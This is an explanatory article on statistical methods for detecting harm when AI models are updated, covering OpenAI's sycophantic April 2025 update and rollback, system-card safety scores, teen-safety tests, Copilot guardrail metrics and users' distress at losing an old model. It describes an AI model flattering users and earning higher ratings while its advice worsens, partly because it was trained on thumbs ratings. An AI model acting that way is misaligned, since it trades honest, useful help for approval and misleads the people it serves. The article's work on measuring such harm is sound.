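OpenAI released the update because its metrics were good, despite a few testers' unease. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about a day.

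### What the recorded measures could have revealed

Suppose an update like this one affects three kinds of user. Each user rates the model, and an independent reader scores the quality of its advice on the same scale. The numbers are invented.

| Kind of user | Share of users | Change in the user's rating | Change in the quality of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys the flattery | 30% | +0.4 | −0.5 |
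| Finds the flattery irritating | 5% | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Gets the same answers as before | 65% | 0 | 0 |
| All users, on average | | +0.07 | −0.175 |

The average rating rises, so the update looks better in an ordinary A/B test. A bounded-null test on the ratings could at best detect the irritated 5%, and it would miss any harm to the 30% who enjoy the flattery because their ratings went up.

The developer would not need a bounded-null test if it measured the quality of advice. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, an ordinary test of the average has 80% power to detect this loss with about 400 users on each version. OpenAI's first mistake was therefore its choice of outcome, and its second was relying on the average.

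Thumbs ratings were an especially weak check on this update because OpenAI had also used them in training. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will probably get more of them in an A/B test too, whether or not its advice is better.

Thumbs ratings also give a rank statistic little information. Suppose the outcome is whether a user gave any thumbs-down during the test. Each user then has one of only two scores, so ranking the users shows only how many on each version gave a thumbs-down. If the update makes 50 users give a thumbs-down and stops 60 others from doing so, the bounded null is false, but the Stephenson test has no more chance of finding the harm than a test of the average.

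Side-by-side preferences look more promising. Each user picks the better of two answers, one from each version, so the developer learns how the same person judges both, which an ordinary A/B test never reveals. But chance has a large effect when each user makes only a few choices. Among 1,000 users who have no preference, about one would pick the old version's answer ten times out of ten. After Bonferroni's correction for 1,000 users, the developer would need about 15 choices out of 15 to conclude that a user prefers the old version. Users who enjoy flattery will also still pick the flattering answer.

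### Testers and volunteers

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with behaviour even when A/B results look good. Fisher's tea tasting suggests a way to give testers' impressions more weight. A developer could put four of eight questions, chosen at random, to the new version and the other four to the old one, then ask a tester to pick the four answers that feel worse. As with the cups, a tester who was guessing would pick all four of the new version's answers only one time in 70. A correct pick would be harder to dismiss than a remark that something feels off, though it would not show how many users the update harms.

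OpenAI also proposed an "alpha" phase in which users opt in to try a new version and give direct feedback. They could report faults that no metric covers. It is not a randomised test, though, because users choose the new version themselves, and volunteers are probably keener on new models than most users.

The developer could get both by giving the new version to a random half of the volunteers. A bounded-null test would then be valid for the volunteers, but finding no harm among them would be weak evidence about people who never volunteer.

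### Counting bad answers during an A/B test

By November 2025 OpenAI was using an outcome that doesn't depend on what users like. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) is one of the documents in which the company publishes safety results for a new model. During its A/B tests, OpenAI estimated how often the model gave undesired answers in sensitive conversations. These are its results on two topics, next to the offline scores (higher is better):

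| New version and topic | Offline score, old version | Offline score, new version | Result during A/B testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant, mental health | 0.944 | 0.883 | Slightly better, low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, emotional reliance | 0.986 | 0.945 | Worse, low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, mental health | 0.466 | 0.684 | Slightly better, low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, emotional reliance | 0.812 | 0.785 | Better, high confidence |

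The two methods disagree about the direction of the change in two of the four rows. OpenAI explains that the offline prompts are close to a worst case, typically very long conversations that already contain bad answers from earlier models. Both results could be right if a new version does better in ordinary conversations and worse in the hardest ones. The people who have those hardest conversations may be the few users a developer is worried about, so a good A/B result is a poor reason to ignore the offline decline.

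OpenAI warns that the A/B estimates have "wide error bars" because undesired answers are very rare and the tests are fairly small. Suppose one user in 10,000 gets such an answer with the old version and the new version doubles that risk. A test at the 5% level would need about 185,000 users on each version for 80% power. A rank statistic wouldn't reduce that number, because getting a bad answer is again a yes-or-no outcome. Scoring how bad each answer was would give the Stephenson test more information.

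### Safety scores by category

Offline scores can also reveal losses that an overall average would hide. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares ChatGPT's default model before and after an update on 3 October 2025. Scores rose in 12 of 13 categories of disallowed content, including emotional reliance (from 0.507 to 0.976) and mental health (from 0.273 to 0.926), but fell for extremism, from 0.933 to 0.925.

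The drop in the extremism score may be due to chance. If the category had 1,000 prompts, the drop would amount to eight more bad answers, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size. When OpenAI published scores for the same two versions again in November, the extremism score rose from 0.922 to 0.978, although the prompts or the grading may have changed in between. The evidence for a loss in factual accuracy is stronger. On a set of 4,000 factual questions, the hallucination rate rose from 0.49 to 0.52.

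Part of the large gains may come from the choice of prompts, because OpenAI built the test sets around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two versions each fail on a tenth of all prompts, but on different ones. On a test set made up only of the old version's failures, the old version would score 0 and the new version 1, even though they are equally safe overall. OpenAI's test sets are not that extreme, but the selection favours the new version.

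Offline tests have a great advantage over A/B tests because both versions can answer the same prompt. With scores of 0.933 for the old version and 0.925 for the new one on 1,000 prompts, the number of prompts that only the old version handles safely could be anything from 8 to 75. An A/B test would not narrow that range, but OpenAI could count those prompts offline, ideally after drawing several answers to each. It publishes only the average for each category.

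But the category scores measure responses to test prompts, not effects on users. To work out what a change in the extremism score means for a group of users, a developer would have to know how often the group's members have conversations in that category and how closely those conversations resemble the test prompts. OpenAI says its error rates do not represent average traffic, so the category scores are only indirect evidence about user groups.

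### Tests for users under 18

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August 2026 update, includes the company's first separate evaluations for users under 18. OpenAI found no statistically significant differences from the earlier models in these evaluations. But in simulated conversations about self-harm, which were not specific to teenagers, the larger of the two new models (GPT-5.6 Sol) did significantly worse than the model it replaced.

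OpenAI responded that it had seen no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm in its online experiments, and that it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. It also noted that the offline prompts were deliberately hard. The safeguards around the model in the finished product might explain some of the difference, and OpenAI says it uses an extra safeguard to keep graphic sexual content from reaching users. But the online result is weak evidence of safety unless the experiments were very large, for the same reason that the GPT-5.1 estimates were uncertain. Ruling out an increase would require a test with a non-inferiority margin.

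OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for the October update, again has a separate section on users under 18.

Outsiders can run tests like these too. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a Teen mode in August 2026. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but the institute found that some protections had worsened. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and the parent received no alert.

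The missing alerts are direct evidence of a fault, whatever the old version did. The before-and-after comparison is harder to interpret because OpenAI had introduced new default models 12 days before it announced Teen mode. If the first round of prompts was run before the new models were introduced, they could have caused some of the decline. The prompts also came from testers, so the results do not show how often real teenagers encounter these failures.

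### GitHub Copilot's guardrails

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) gives an unusually full account of how Microsoft engineers A/B test model updates. Copilot suggests edits while a programmer types. The engineers wanted to replace three specialised models with one without making suggestions worse.

For each experiment they drew a new random sample of users and split it equally between the versions, usually for at least a week. None of the reported experiments had a sample ratio mismatch. The guardrail metrics included how many suggestions each user accepted, dismissed and ignored, and how much accepted code the user kept.

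These guardrails did detect a regression. In an early experiment without the separate model for completing code at the cursor, users accepted fewer suggestions and kept less code. The engineers responded with more training on completion. In the final comparison, dismissed suggestions per user were 10.06% lower with the merged model and changes to the editor, but the difference was not significant after Bonferroni correction. The estimated effects on retained code were slightly negative and also not significant.

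The engineers do not take such results as proof that two versions are equivalent. They delay a launch if the data are too uncertain to rule out a regression, which shifts some of the burden of proof to the update.

One fault was that the model sometimes wrote the right code in the wrong place. For example, if a programmer was adding a password field after each email field, the model might put the next one before the email field. The A/B test showed no significant regression in any guardrail metric. The engineers found the fault by using the tool themselves, retrained the model, and later wrote 19 test cases to catch known failures early.

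A bounded-null test might have found the fault, which probably annoyed only programmers who were making that kind of edit, and Microsoft had a count of dismissed suggestions for every user. But with raw counts, a programmer who always dismisses 200 suggestions a week would rank as worse off than one whose dismissals had jumped from 20 to 60, so the Stephenson statistic would mostly reflect which version the heavy users got.

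The remedy is to subtract each user's dismissals in the week before the test. If b is that earlier count, the unit-level effect does not change:

(Y(1) − b) − (Y(0) − b) = Y(1) − Y(0).

The heavy user now has a change of 0 and the harmed user a change of 40, so the harmed user ranks as worse off. Ranking users by their change works best when their habits are steady from week to week. Even then, the engineers would have to look at the suggestions to find out what had gone wrong.

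Microsoft's null hypothesis for each metric was that the two versions did not differ. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI reports testing a bounded null for any of these updates.

### When users miss the old version

Some users suffer because an update takes away a model they were attached to. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes how Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied two such cases. In February 2023 the companion app Replika suddenly removed erotic roleplay. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT, reportedly making the chatbot colder and less sycophantic.

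The researchers classified 54,861 posts on Reddit forums about the two products from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Many users wrote as if they had lost a person. Among posts that expressed this loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

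Each forum's users all faced the update at about the same time, so the study was not a randomised experiment. Boles notes that people who post on Reddit are more likely to be heavy users, and that the study analysed their language without assessing their health.

The percentages are also shares of posts, not people. If nobody changed their mind but unhappy Replika users began to post about four times as often, negative posts would rise from 13% to 38%. For ChatGPT, posting twice as often would be enough to explain the rise. The study is good evidence that some people were distressed, but it can't show how many.

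An A/B test analysed with the Stephenson statistic could have shown more if the outcome it measured reflected the loss. Time spent chatting might not reflect it, because an upset user could leave or could spend hours trying to bring the old personality back. Regular mood ratings would be better if enough users agreed to give them.

If a test for harm measured how much people like the model, it might well have passed the sycophantic update of April 2025 and rejected GPT-5, which was less sycophantic, even though OpenAI considered the April update the mistake. Because no statistical method can determine whether losing a flattering companion counts as harm, a developer has to decide that before the test.

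The developer should also test existing and new users separately. New users have no old version to miss, so testing them can't reveal this kind of harm. Existing users may or may not get over the change in a few weeks, so a one-week test can't show whether the harm lasts.
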